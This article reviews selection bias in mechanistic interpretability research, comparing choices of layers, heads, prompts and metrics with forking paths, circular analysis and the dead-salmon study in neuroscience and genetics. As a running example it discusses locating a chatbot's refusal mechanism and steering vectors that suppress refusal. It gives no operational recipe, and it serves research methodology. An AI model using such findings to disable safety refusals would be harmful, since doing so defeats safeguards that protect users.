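# Selection bias in where interpretability researchers choose to look

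## How an interpretability study chooses where to look

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by examining the computations inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), contrasts it with behavioural testing, which compares only the network's inputs and outputs. Much of the work aims to make AI safer. For example, a researcher may want to know what inside a chatbot makes it refuse a dangerous request, and how easily someone could disable that mechanism.

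A language model has too many internal parts for researchers to test every combination, so they examine some parts on some inputs. This can cause selection bias, a systematic error in a conclusion that comes from which parts, inputs or results they examined or reported. One view is that the choice of where to look systematically shapes the mechanism that researchers report, above all for safety behaviours such as refusal, and that a different but equally defensible choice would often have produced a different explanation. The other view is that searching in chosen places is sound practice, because prior knowledge and early scans that take little compute point to the parts that matter, and later tests expose bad guesses.

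### One prompt inside a small model

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how the language model GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the name that appears only once. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters. That is tiny by current standards, but the model is open, takes little compute to run, and is still a standard test subject.

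The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The Mary sentence has 14 of them: thirteen words and a comma. Each token occupies a token position, and in a chatbot the formatting symbols that separate one speaker's turn from the next occupy positions too. At every position the model holds a vector, a long list of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. This vector begins as a code for the token and its place in the sentence. Twelve layers then process it in turn, and each adds its output to the running total. Apart from a rescaling step, the vector that leaves the last layer is a plain sum:

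final vector = starting vector + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + (attention₂ + MLP₂) + … + (attention₁₂ + MLP₁₂)

Because the contributions add up, a researcher can take one out and see what changes.

The attention term in each bracket comes from attention heads, which move information from earlier token positions to the current one. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, which run in parallel. A head at the final "to" can read information from the position of "Mary". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms the information at each position separately. Since heads use only the current position and earlier ones, the vector at "Mary" contains no information about the drink that comes later in the sentence. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" measures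 how strongly the model favours the right name.

Components are parts that a researcher can study separately, such as heads, MLP layers and single neurons. A circuit is a set of components and connections that, according to the researchers, carries out a behaviour.

### Reading internal activity and changing it

Some techniques only read a model's internal activity, while others alter it and record the effect on the output. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the difference between what a model represents and what it uses.

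A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to recover some property from a model's internal activity, which it reads without changing. For the Mary task, a researcher could collect the vectors at the last position of a thousand sentences, label each sentence by whether the correct name came first or second, and train a probe to predict the label. If the probe succeeds, the information is present there, but the model may not use it, as Belinkov (2021) stressed in *Probing Classifiers*. A probe can also find only the properties that someone thought to label.

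Ablation directly tests whether a model uses a component. The researcher removes the component's contribution, either by setting it to zero or by replacing it with its average over many sentences, and measures how the output changes. Wang and colleagues preferred the average, because zero is an arbitrary value and later layers may depend on the usual level of activity. However, ablation doesn't identify what the component did. If the preference for "Mary" collapses, the component may have tracked who gave the drink, or it may have done something as general as marking the text as English.

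Activation patching narrows this down by replacing internal activity from one input with activity from another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Researchers choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the Mary sentence and a version in which Mary gives the drink, so that the right answer becomes "John". They run the model on the original prompt and save its activity, then run it on the second prompt while overwriting the activity of one component, or the residual stream at one layer and position, with the saved version. If this shifts the model's output towards "Mary", the saved activity carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. The comparison leaves out whatever the prompts share, such as their grammar and language.

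Steering means adding a vector to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. The usual method, described in *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026), starts from two sets of prompts, one that shows the wanted behaviour and one that shows the unwanted behaviour. The steering vector *v* is the average activity on the first set minus the average on the second, at a chosen layer. While the model runs, the researcher replaces its activity *x* at that layer with *x* + α*v*, where α sets the strength of the steering. Success shows that this direction can control the behaviour, but not whether the model relies on the same direction without steering.

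### The choices in a typical study

Researchers first choose a behaviour to study, and convenience strongly influences that choice. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives practical reasons for returning to the Mary task: the answer is a single token and so easy to score, the sentences vary in controlled ways, and earlier work on the circuit exists for comparison. Refusal is less convenient to study. Barez and colleagues note that most methods for finding circuits explain the production of one specific token, whereas a refusal runs over many, so a researcher has to choose a token or phrase to represent it. Researchers then choose a model. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, report no consensus on which networks the field should treat as its equivalent of the fruit fly.

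Researchers next choose the prompts. Wang and colleagues generated theirs from 15 templates, filled with random names, places and objects. Patching also needs a second set of prompts for comparison, and the choice of that set excludes some token positions from the search. The Mary sentence and its comparison sentence are identical for their first nine tokens. Since later tokens can't affect earlier positions, the model's internal activity at those nine positions is the same in both runs. Patching there cannot change anything, whatever the model does with the names at that stage. Replacing "Mary" with "Alice" in the opening clause would create differences from the second position onward.

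Researchers must also choose token positions and layers. They often choose the last position because, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains, only that position has access to the whole prompt. Many studies examine only some of the layers and positions. The probes in *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), for instance, cover roughly every fourth layer and nine token positions. Researchers often use an early result to choose the layer. The steering vector in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) comes from layer 40, which is in the middle of the range where a probe's accuracy had levelled off and leaves half the network to process the change. According to *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), however, choosing the layer where a property is easiest to read cannot distinguish information that the layer encodes from information that the model uses.

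Researchers also choose which type of component to study. Wang and colleagues concentrated on attention heads, did not intervene on MLPs, and left the MLPs' role in the task to future work. In a targeted study, researchers examine components, positions or prompts that they picked in advance or because of an early result. In an exhaustive sweep, they test every member of a stated class, such as all the heads in a model.

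Researchers can miss components because of the intervention they choose. Heimersheim and Nanda give a thought experiment in which two components, A and B, feed a third. If the third needs both, restoring A alone in a disrupted run has no effect because B is still disrupted, but disrupting A alone in a healthy run breaks the behaviour. If either one is enough, restoring A alone brings the behaviour back, but disrupting A alone has no visible effect because B is still intact. A researcher who patches in only one direction will therefore miss A in one of the two cases.

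Metrics also differ in how they register the same change. Adding 2 to a word's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, and a count of correct answers changes only when the top-ranked word does. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers most, but it can also mislead, because damage that only weakens the wrong answer looks like an improvement.

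Finally, researchers decide what to publish. Sharkey and colleagues describe a loop in which researchers guess at a component's function, design an experiment, revise the guess and try again. They note that papers usually present only the final description. Many of the steps in this loop depend on the results of the previous step, which statisticians call forking paths.

### The size of the search

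GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Ablating each head in turn is quick. But a head may matter at one token position and not at another, and a 20-token prompt has 144 × 20 = 2,880 pairs of head and position.

Testing heads one at a time also misses those that cover for each other, as A and B do in the thought experiment. To catch these, a researcher has to remove several together, and the number of different sets of five heads is

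(144 × 143 × 142 × 141 × 140) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 481,008,528.

At a thousand tests a second, those tests would take five and a half days for a single prompt. There are about 1.6 quadrillion sets of five head-position pairs on the 20-token prompt. These counts exclude the 12 MLP layers and the connections between components. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, counts 32,491 connections when each head's three kinds of input are treated separately. The totals rise steeply in larger models. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120 heads.

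An exhaustive sweep is exhaustive only within the class of interventions it tests. A researcher who ablates all 144 attention heads one at a time has tested every head individually but almost none of the possible combinations.

### Four kinds of selection

The simplest form of selection is to search only part of the model. A study that does this can describe one mechanism accurately and still miss another in a layer it didn't test. If researchers test only attention heads, an MLP that does essential work will not appear in their results, however large its effect. The method of measurement also limits what a study can find. *What Would Falsify It?* acknowledges that its tests, by construction, could not detect a pathway that needs coordinated changes at several positions, even if one existed. Barez and colleagues apply the point to refusal, noting that a direction in the residual stream that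 steers a model towards or away from refusing may be only one of the ways the model represents refusal, or only part of one.

Testing a component on a narrow set of prompts can lead researchers to assign it the wrong role. For example, a head that copies any word that stands out in a passage would look like a head for names if names were the only such words in the test sentences. More tests on the same kind of sentence would not correct the label. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore limit every patching result to the range of prompts used to obtain it. A broader set of prompts does not fully solve the problem. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that a model uses different mechanisms for different examples of the "same" task, in which case a single circuit fitted to all of them would blend those mechanisms.

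Researchers inflate an effect when they use the same data to select the component with the strongest result and to show that it matters, which is called double dipping. Each measured effect is the true effect plus some random error, and the error for the top-ranked component is probably positive. Suppose that none of the 144 heads has any effect, and that the errors are independent and normally distributed. The largest measured effect will still be, on average, about 2.6 standard errors above zero, which would look like strong evidence if researchers had tested only that head. With 2,880 candidates, the figure is about 3.5. A wider search therefore lowers the risk of missing a mechanism but increases this inflation, unless researchers measure the selected component again on held-out data, which played no part in the selection. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal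 Claims?*, used half of 200 examples to choose the five strongest of 144 heads and the other half to measure them.

Publishing only the cases that worked overstates the success rate. If researchers look for a circuit behind twenty behaviours and write up only the five where they find a convincing one, readers see a method that succeeds every time, even if no paper contains an error. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) list cherry-picking tasks and examples among the field's pitfalls and ask researchers to report negative cases. The choice of behaviour can have a similar effect before any experiment begins. Researchers have deliberately studied tasks that are simple to define and analyse, and the results make circuit discovery look easier than it would be for an arbitrary task. Sharkey and colleagues call this "streetlight interpretability",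 after the joke about the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there.

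## The case that the place searched decides the mechanism reported

Critics of interpretability worry more about researchers who search where it is easiest and find something than about those who search there and find nothing. A large model has so many layers, heads and token positions that a search in almost any sensible place may turn up activity that predicts or changes a behaviour. The researcher can then give a reasonable account of that activity and report it as the mechanism, although a colleague who started elsewhere would have reported a different one. This can happen even if nobody cheats and every step is correct. The critics take the argument from statistics and most of their evidence from older sciences, in which researchers also had far more places to search than time to search them.

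### How a single analysis can stand for many

A researcher who runs twenty tests and reports the best one will often report a fluke. Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that a researcher who runs only one test can have the same problem.

Their argument starts from the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. Scientists usually call a result significant when this probability is below 0.05, so if there is no effect, only about one study in twenty should reach significance. That rate holds only if the researcher would have run the same test whatever data the study had produced.

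In the simplest case only one test is possible, and its result T(y) depends on the data y alone. Where several tests are possible, a researcher can settle all the choices, φ, before seeing the data, which gives T(y; φ). Fishing is the opposite extreme, in which the researcher runs every test and reports the most impressive result. Gelman and Loken focus on a practice between these two, in which the researcher runs one test but the data influenced which one. They write this as T(y; φ(y)), because the choices are now a function of the data. The one-in-twenty guarantee fails, since other data would have led to other tests, each with its own chance of a fluke. Researchers tend to answer this criticism by saying they did not go fishing, which may be true even if they did not fix their choices in advance.

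In a made-up example from Gelman and Loken, a researcher expects Democrats to do better on a maths test when the questions are about health care, and Republicans to do better when they are about the military. If the pattern appears only among men, that fits the theory, because men might be more ideological. It would also fit if the pattern appeared only among women, who might be more sensitive to context. The researcher also has to decide where on a seven-point scale a Democrat begins and what to do with independents. Each decision looks like common sense once the data are in, and the researcher never feels that they made a choice.

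Two 2013 papers in the same journal show how much choice "standard practice" leaves researchers. Both compared women at different points in the menstrual cycle. Beall and Tracy, who studied the colour of women's clothes, compared days 6 to 14 with all other days. Durante and colleagues, who studied voting, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Either group could have defended the other's rule if that rule had suited its own data better. Gelman (2018) called this problem "multiple potential testing" in a blog post, *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis*.

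### The same argument for a choice of layer

Suppose a researcher expects one direction in the residual stream to control whether a chatbot with 32 layers refuses a request. They train a probe at every layer, see that its accuracy levels off around layer 14, build a steering vector there and find that it suppresses refusals. They have steered only once, at one layer, but they would have steered at layer 20 if accuracy had levelled off there. If the last token position had given a weak result, they might have moved to one of the formatting symbols before it, and they could have justified the move. If steering had worked only on requests about weapons, the paper would have described a mechanism for refusing requests about weapons. The researchers mentioned earlier who steered at layer 40 made this kind of choice openly.

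How much harm the choice does depends on how closely the early results are tied to the final one. Imagine that steering has no real effect at any of the 32 layers, and that a test at each layer has a 5% chance of looking significant. If the early results lead the researcher to whichever layer happens to look best, and the errors at different layers are independent, the chance of a false finding is

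1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81.

If the early results are unrelated to those errors, the chance stays at 0.05. A real study falls somewhere between the two, and readers cannot tell where because they see only the path the researcher took.

Gelman and Loken concede that none of this would matter much where real differences are large, samples are large and measurements are precise. Much interpretability work fits that description. A steering vector can have a dramatic effect, and researchers can measure it on as many prompts as they like. So the argument is weaker as a warning about flukes in language model research than in small psychology experiments.

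It also has a part that large samples do not answer. Gelman and Loken point out that one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones. "This model has a mechanism for refusing" is a loose hypothesis of this kind. A direction at layer 14, a handful of heads at layer 9, or an MLP at layer 20 might each support it. All of these effects could be real, and then testing more prompts would not eliminate any of them. Where the researcher searches determines which one they call the mechanism. This is the strongest version of the critics' case, and it does not depend on noise.

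Researchers might reply that they would have done the same whatever the data had looked like. Gelman and Loken find this implausible and ask why, in that case, the researchers did not preregister, that is, publish the plan beforehand. Researchers might instead accept that different data would have produced a different paper, and say that a paper should report what they found. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with this, but they think it makes the result exploratory, and the p-value no longer counts as evidence. For the chatbot, the claim that adding this vector at layer 14 suppresses refusal still holds, but one successful intervention is not enough to establish the larger claim that refusal works through a direction at layer 14.

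### The dead salmon

The critics' favourite precedents come from brain imaging because its researchers face a similar search. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, a rough sign of neural activity, in tens or hundreds of thousands of small cubes of tissue called voxels. Researchers look for voxels whose signal changes with the task.

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a scanner. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest, using a common threshold of p < 0.001 for each voxel and requiring at least three neighbouring voxels to pass. Of the 8,064 voxels searched, 16 were significant, and several formed a cluster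 inside the fish's brain cavity. After standard corrections for the number of tests, no voxel was significant, even at much more lenient thresholds.

By chance, about eight of 8,064 voxels would pass a threshold of 0.001, and because neighbouring voxels share much of their noise, false positives tend to form clusters that look like a brain region. Every major software package already included corrections for this, but many researchers left them out. In the full article on the salmon, Bennett and colleagues found that 193 of 260 fMRI studies in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 had used them, as had 15 of 25 in a journal of social neuroscience. At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 had. They also complained that some researchers chose which comparisons to correct based on the results.

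The salmon shows what happens when researchers test many places and treat each test as if it were the only one. At the same threshold, a scan of GPT-2 small's 2,880 pairs of head and position on a 20-token prompt would produce about three false alarms. The comparison with a neural network is otherwise poor. The salmon's "activity" came from scanner noise, whereas a researcher can read a model's internal activity exactly, and the same prompt gives essentially the same numbers each time. The remaining noise comes mostly from the sample of prompts, and a researcher can easily check for false alarms by writing or generating more of those in minutes. They can also easily ablate the suspicious component to test its effect, which is not an option with a healthy volunteer's brain.

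### Regions chosen for the result they should test

Many brain-imaging researchers have also made the subtler mistake of double dipping. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, came across it because some published numbers looked too good. One study, for instance, reported a correlation of 0.88 between distress at social rejection and activity in one part of the brain, in 13 people. Measurement error limits how high an observed correlation should be:

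observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure A × reliability of measure B).

Reliability is the degree to which a measure produces the same result when repeated. Vul and colleagues put it at about 0.8 for a good personality questionnaire and at 0.7 or less for a voxel. Even a perfect relationship should therefore produce an average correlation of about 0.75, but the literature contained many higher correlations.

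Vul and colleagues collected 55 articles, asked the authors how they had calculated their correlations, and received replies about 53. In 28 of these articles, the researchers had correlated every voxel with the personality measure, kept those above a threshold, and reported the correlation in the voxels they had kept. Vul and colleagues simulated this procedure on pure noise, with 10 simulated subjects and 10,000 voxels, and it produced very high correlations and clean-looking scatter plots. They also checked 3,315 stocks over ten trading days and found some whose prices had a correlation of −0.87 with the temperature on an Alaskan island.

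One of their examples bears on claims that different parts of a model do different jobs. A study of jealousy reported that activity in one brain region correlated with jealousy in men (0.88) but not in women (−0.03), while a second region showed the reverse (0.88 in women, −0.07 in men). The researchers had picked the first region for its correlation in men and the second for its correlation in women, so selection favoured a high value for only one of the two correlations in each region. This could make the regions look specialised even if they weren't. The same could happen if someone picks the attention head with the largest effect on refusals about drugs and another with the largest effect on refusals about weapons, then compares the two on the prompts used to pick them.

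Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, found that the problem extended well beyond personality research. They read all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found double dipping in 57; another 20 gave too little detail to judge. To demonstrate the problem, they used scans of people judging either whether each pictured object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They chose voxels using all the data, then split the data in half, training a classifier on one half and testing it on the other. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the judgement with more than 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and it did equally well when they replaced the scans with random numbers.

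When they chose the voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the judgement also fell to chance, but accuracy for the kind of object fell only to about 75%. The original analysis had made the two results on real scans look alike, although the first was false and the second was only inflated. The error came from holding back test data only after selecting the voxels, when those data had already influenced the selection.

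An interpretability researcher who uses every prompt to choose a layer and then cross-validates a probe at that layer repeats this mistake. The bias should usually be smaller, though. Choosing one layer out of 32 allows much less fitting to noise than choosing hundreds of voxels out of tens of thousands, and new prompts cost far less than new volunteers. The risk grows when researchers select from thousands of neurons using a few dozen examples.

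Kriegeskorte and colleagues also distinguish two biases that selection can cause. They focus on distorted estimates and leave selective reporting of accurate results to wider debate. The second bias matters more to the claim that place decides mechanism, because fresh data can correct a distorted estimate but cannot stop an accurate, partial finding from being taken as the whole account. To avoid selection altogether, they suggest mapping the whole measured volume and reporting every location equally. A brain map made this way still omits whatever fMRI cannot detect. A researcher can record everything in a model, but doing so does not test every combination.

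### Seventy teams and one dataset

The salmon and the inflated correlations show what one group can do wrong. The Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction Study, whose results appeared in 2020, tested how much competent groups would differ when they made their own choices. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* reports that 70 teams received the same scans of 108 people performing a task about risky decisions. For each of the same nine hypotheses, every team had to answer yes or no to whether activity in a named brain region was significantly related to some feature of the task.

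No two teams analysed the data in the same way. In the study's published results, the share of teams that answered yes ranged from 5.7% to 84.3% across the nine hypotheses. Teams largely agreed at those extremes; at 5.7%, all but four of the 70 teams said no. They disagreed more on the hypotheses in between, even among teams whose maps of brain activity had been very similar at an intermediate stage. When the organisers combined the teams' maps, however, they found significant agreement about which regions were active.

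Critics cite the study as evidence that the analyst's choices help to shape the result. It does show the effect of forking paths, but it is weaker evidence about where researchers look, because the organisers had named the regions in advance. The teams differed in how they cleaned and modelled the data and where they set the threshold for significance. The nearest equivalents in interpretability are the choice between ablation and patching, the choice of metric, and the cut-off above which a head counts as part of a circuit. The teams' maps agreed better than their verdicts, so part of the disagreement came from converting a graded result into a yes or a no. A researcher who lists the heads "in" a circuit does something similar, and two lists can differ a good deal even when the measurements behind them are close.

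Results from other fields are both more and less reassuring. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* reports 38 analyses of shared data from a technique that measures blood oxygen with light. At least 80% of the teams agreed on five of the seven group-level hypotheses. In *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research*, Cassee and Feldt (2025) identified nine decisions in one published study that could defensibly have been made differently. They ran all 3,072 combinations, and only six reproduced the published results. The two figures measure different things, because teams of experts tend to make choices that experts like, while running every combination gives unusual choices equal weight.

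Interpretability researchers can settle disagreements by experiment, which the 70 teams could not do because they had only a fixed set of scans. Two groups that disagree about an open model can each run the other's analysis on it, then ablate both proposed mechanisms, separately and together, to see what is left. The critics can fairly reply that this helps only if a second group investigates.

### Genes and neurons picked in advance

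Researchers studying the inheritance of depression used theory to choose where to look. For years, they concentrated on a short list of candidate genes that affect serotonin and other chemicals that antidepressants act on. Small studies reported links, which encouraged more studies of the same genes. Once researchers could measure variation across the whole genome in very large samples, they found that the favoured genes had no stronger connection with depression than genes nobody had singled out.

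Two kinds of selection combined here, because researchers searched only a small part of the genome and journals mostly received reports of the searches that succeeded. For critics of interpretability, the lesson is that reasonable prior knowledge can still misdirect a search. Pharmacology supported the focus on serotonin, yet that focus kept a field looking in the wrong place for a long time. A researcher who goes straight to the middle layers because earlier papers found refusal there relies on similar prior knowledge.

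The analogy with genetics is weaker on effect size and ease of checking. A single common genetic variant changes the risk of depression so little that small studies were unlikely to tell a real link from noise, whereas some attention heads have effects large enough to see on a handful of prompts. Geneticists also waited years for large samples, while ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in turn is quick. But a genome-wide scan and a sweep of the heads both test one item at a time, so both would miss a set that matters only in combination.

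In single-cell neurophysiology, selection bias begins with the instruments. An electrode moving through the visual cortex picks up large, busy cells more easily than small or quiet ones. The researcher may then keep only the cells that respond to the patterns shown on a screen. Kriegeskorte and colleagues cite restricting a detailed analysis to neurons with certain response properties as a standard example of selection. An account of the visual cortex based on such cells can describe each of them correctly and still be wrong about the cortex, because the silent cells may be doing something that the patterns didn't test.

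A researcher can record every neuron in a language model, loud or quiet, so the electrode's limits don't apply. But the prompts play the same role as the patterns on the screen. Someone who runs a few hundred harmful requests through a chatbot and studies the neurons that respond most strongly has made the same selection as the physiologist. The neurons that determine what counts as harmful in an unusual case may barely respond, and this selection would exclude them from the start.

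### From brains to language models

Some AI safety researchers think interpretability already shows these symptoms, and their first complaint is cherry-picking. Early work on image-recognition networks relied heavily on feature visualisation, in which a computer generates a picture that strongly activates a chosen neuron. The published pictures tended to be striking, with recognisable animals or car parts. The critics point out that the pictures for randomly chosen neurons are mostly much harder to describe. They make a similar point about circuits. A network contains an enormous number of possible subnetworks, so a researcher who picks a few in which the neurons seem to fit together, without allowing for all the others, has a good hypothesis but rather little evidence for it.

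The critics extend the complaint to the choice of task. Papers on circuits have often studied small problems, such as simple arithmetic or completing a name, without explaining why those problems were chosen. The critics add that finding a part of a network that performs a task proves less than it seems to. Researchers have made untrained networks perform tasks by deleting some connections and leaving the rest unchanged. A subnetwork may therefore perform a task partly because the search selected connections that make it do so.

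These complaints are about how researchers argue, and they don't establish how often the conclusions are wrong. The critics grant that several of the papers they discuss are fairly convincing, and they praise the ablation tests in Wang and colleagues' work on GPT-2 small. Choosing a clear example to explain an idea is harmless if the paper then tests the idea on examples that weren't hand-picked. The critics do show that readers cannot estimate the success rate from the published examples alone.

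In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) built an equivalent of the dead salmon from BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often use to classify text. They replaced its learned weights with random ones, so the network kept BERT's structure but nothing BERT had learned. They then fed it 300 sentences from IMDb, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, and averaged its activity over each sentence at each layer.

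They then ran two standard analyses. First they found the principal components of the activity, the directions along which it varies most, and tested whether these correlated with the sentence's sentiment. Several did, at p < 0.05. Next they trained a simple probe on the activity to tell positive sentences from negative ones. It beat chance under cross-validation, which tests a probe only on sentences left out of its training.

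The two results probably have different causes. At that threshold, one test in twenty succeeds by luck, and an analysis of many components at many layers includes many tests. Luck is a poor explanation for the probe's result, because the probe was tested on sentences that weren't used to train it. A more likely explanation is that even a random network gives each word its own consistent pattern of numbers. Sentences that contain "wonderful" therefore differ systematically from sentences that contain "awful", and a classifier can learn the difference. The information was in the network's activity, but it came from the words and the network had done nothing useful with it.

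This second result matters more for the argument about place. Suppose a researcher probes one layer of a trained model, finds sentiment there and reports that the layer represents sentiment. If a probe would also have succeeded in a network that had learned nothing about sentiment, its success is weak evidence that the layer does anything in particular, and the report mainly records which layer the researcher picked. When Méloux and colleagues repeated the sentiment test with 1,000 sentences, they could not statistically distinguish any layer of the trained BERT from its random counterparts.

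The demonstration concerns only methods that read activity, and researchers already knew that a probe can recover information a model never uses. A network with random weights also has no behaviour worth explaining. It never refuses anything, for example, so ablating one of its heads could not stop refusals. The demonstration therefore gives no direct reason to doubt results from intervening on a trained model.

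Méloux and colleagues, however, think that interventions have the same problem. They cite exhaustive work on toy models in which methods for finding circuits produced several incompatible explanations of the same network, and even produced explanations of random networks. They attribute this to non-identifiability, meaning that the evidence fits incompatible explanations equally well. Their clearest example involves redundancy. If a model has two parallel pathways, and either one is enough to produce the behaviour, then a circuit containing just one of them will pass the usual test of reproducing that behaviour. Two researchers who began at different layers could each find a different pathway, test it properly and publish it. Each would have described a real mechanism without making a statistical error, and would be wrong only in presenting it as the sole mechanism.

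### What the case predicts

Results from models could contradict the claim that the place searched decides the mechanism reported. This makes it riskier than the claim that place has some influence, which critics can easily defend because almost any choice affects a result somewhat.

If the place searched decides the mechanism reported, researchers who study the same behaviour in the same model but start from different layers, token positions or types of component should report different mechanisms, and each mechanism should pass the tests in its own paper. Refusal should show this clearly because it spans many tokens and offers many places to start. Disabling the reported mechanism should also leave other routes to the same behaviour, which a second search could find. The claim would be weakened if researchers with different starting points kept finding the same components, or if removing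 those components left little of the behaviour.

If the place searched decides the mechanism reported, exhaustive sweeps should find components outside the usual places that matter about as much as the well-known ones. If the sweeps mostly return components that targeted studies had already named, then prior knowledge was a better guide here than in the genetics of depression. Where researchers use internal activity to detect a hidden behaviour, moving the detector to another equally defensible layer should often change the result. Where researchers used narrow prompts to choose neurons and assign them roles, those roles should fail to hold on ordinary text.

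The statistical part of the case leads to separate predictions, which could fail even if the rest of the case is right. Selected components should look weaker on held-out data, and randomly drawn components of similar size should do nearly as well. Many effects in models are large and repeatable, so the critics should expect this drop to be serious mainly in studies that choose among thousands of candidates using few examples. Researchers who commit to a layer, a metric and a set of tasks before they look should also succeed less often than the published record suggests.

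## The case for searching in chosen places

Most interpretability researchers would admit that they look in only a few places. Defenders of this practice can cite a discovery that began with a narrow search and has since been replicated in many models.

### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated sequence. Suppose "Priya Raman" appears early in a text and "Priya" appears again later. At the second "Priya", an induction head attends mostly to "Raman", the token that followed the first "Priya", and raises that token's score. It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which copies into each position some information about the token before it. The position of "Raman" therefore contains information that "Priya" came before it, and the induction head matches the current token against that information.

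Researchers at Anthropic discovered these heads in 2021 in two-layer models without MLPs, which they chose because the models were small enough for them to work through nearly the whole calculation. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues then studied 34 models, many much larger, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They gave each model a string of random tokens followed by the same string again, and looked for heads that attended to the right earlier token and raised that token's score. Because the tokens are random, a head cannot pass this test by using the usual patterns of English. Researchers still use the test. *What Survives the Reset* (2026), for example, counts a head as an induction head if it puts more than 30% of its attention, on average, on the right token.

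Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form in models of every size with more than one layer. The heads appear abruptly, after the model has trained on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Over the same period, models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text, which is one meaning of "in-context learning". The gap in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token grows from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats.

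### Too many combinations to try

Researchers cannot test every combination of attention heads even in GPT-2 small, and defenders of searching in chosen places say prior knowledge is the best guide to which ones to try.

Even researchers who search every attention head must choose which text to use. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports a survey of all 208 heads in Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. The survey used no information about which heads perform induction, yet the strongest induction head ranked third. The same head ranked 203rd on generic text because it does little until a sequence repeats, so a researcher who surveyed the whole model using only generic text would have dismissed it.

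The critics can reply that some exhaustive searches now take very little computing time. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) used a model's weights to score every pair of components in which one could pass information to the other. GPT-2 small has about 633 million such pairs, and scoring them all took 15 seconds on one consumer graphics card. The strongest connections between heads included the known induction circuit, even though Wang did not choose a behaviour in advance.

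Wang also found that the usual list of induction heads left a lot out. One closely connected group of 30 heads in GPT-2 small contained all five of the model's recognised induction heads. Freezing those five at their average output removed 60.8% of the model's ability to copy a repeated random sequence, while freezing all 30 removed 94.7%. Freezing random sets of the same size, spread over the same layers, removed only about 2%. The difference was much larger in GPT-2 medium, where the five strongest induction heads accounted for 4.7% of copying and a group of 47 accounted for 93.4%.

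Part of this gap is to be expected. The group of 30 includes the previous-token head that supplies the induction heads, so freezing that head disables them too. A larger model probably also has more induction heads, so any five are a smaller share of the total. Even so, a researcher who ablated only the five best-scoring heads in GPT-2 medium would have concluded that induction heads hardly matter for copying.

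Defenders of targeted work can answer that Wang relied on it too. The map shows which components could communicate, but not what the information is for. Wang knew which group to ablate and how to measure the damage because earlier researchers had worked out what induction heads do. A map of pairs also leaves larger combinations untested. The number of combinations still justifies a guided search, but it doesn't justify skipping a complete scan that takes seconds or minutes.

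### Exploring first and testing later

Gelman helped supply the critics' main statistical argument, but in *Forking paths and workflow in statistical practice and communication*, Gelman (2024) writes that "Forking paths are a good thing". He intends the metaphor as a warning about naive readings of p-values, not as an objection to exploration or flexible analysis. He sees a preregistered plan as a minimum that researchers can go beyond. Alexander Fleming, for example, could have preregistered his work on bacteria and still noticed the mould that led to penicillin.

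Defenders treat finding a hypothesis and testing it as separate jobs, so a good hypothesis can come from a hunch, a convenient layer or an accident, provided the test is fair. Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned this into working rules in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from late 2025. Researchers may follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks. They should then find an objective test of what they think they have learned, and drop the project if they can't. The test should concern the model's behaviour, because it is too easy to show that some internal feature is "causally meaningful".

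One of the team's examples comes from a project on why models make up facts. The researchers stumbled on internal features that seemed to distinguish people and things the model knew about from those it didn't. When they altered the activity of these features, the model either invented answers where it would have said "I don't know" or said "I don't know" to simple questions it could have answered, depending on the change. They had found the features without looking at whether the model declined to answer, so the result was not built into the selection. This avoids the double dipping that inflated the brain-imaging correlations.

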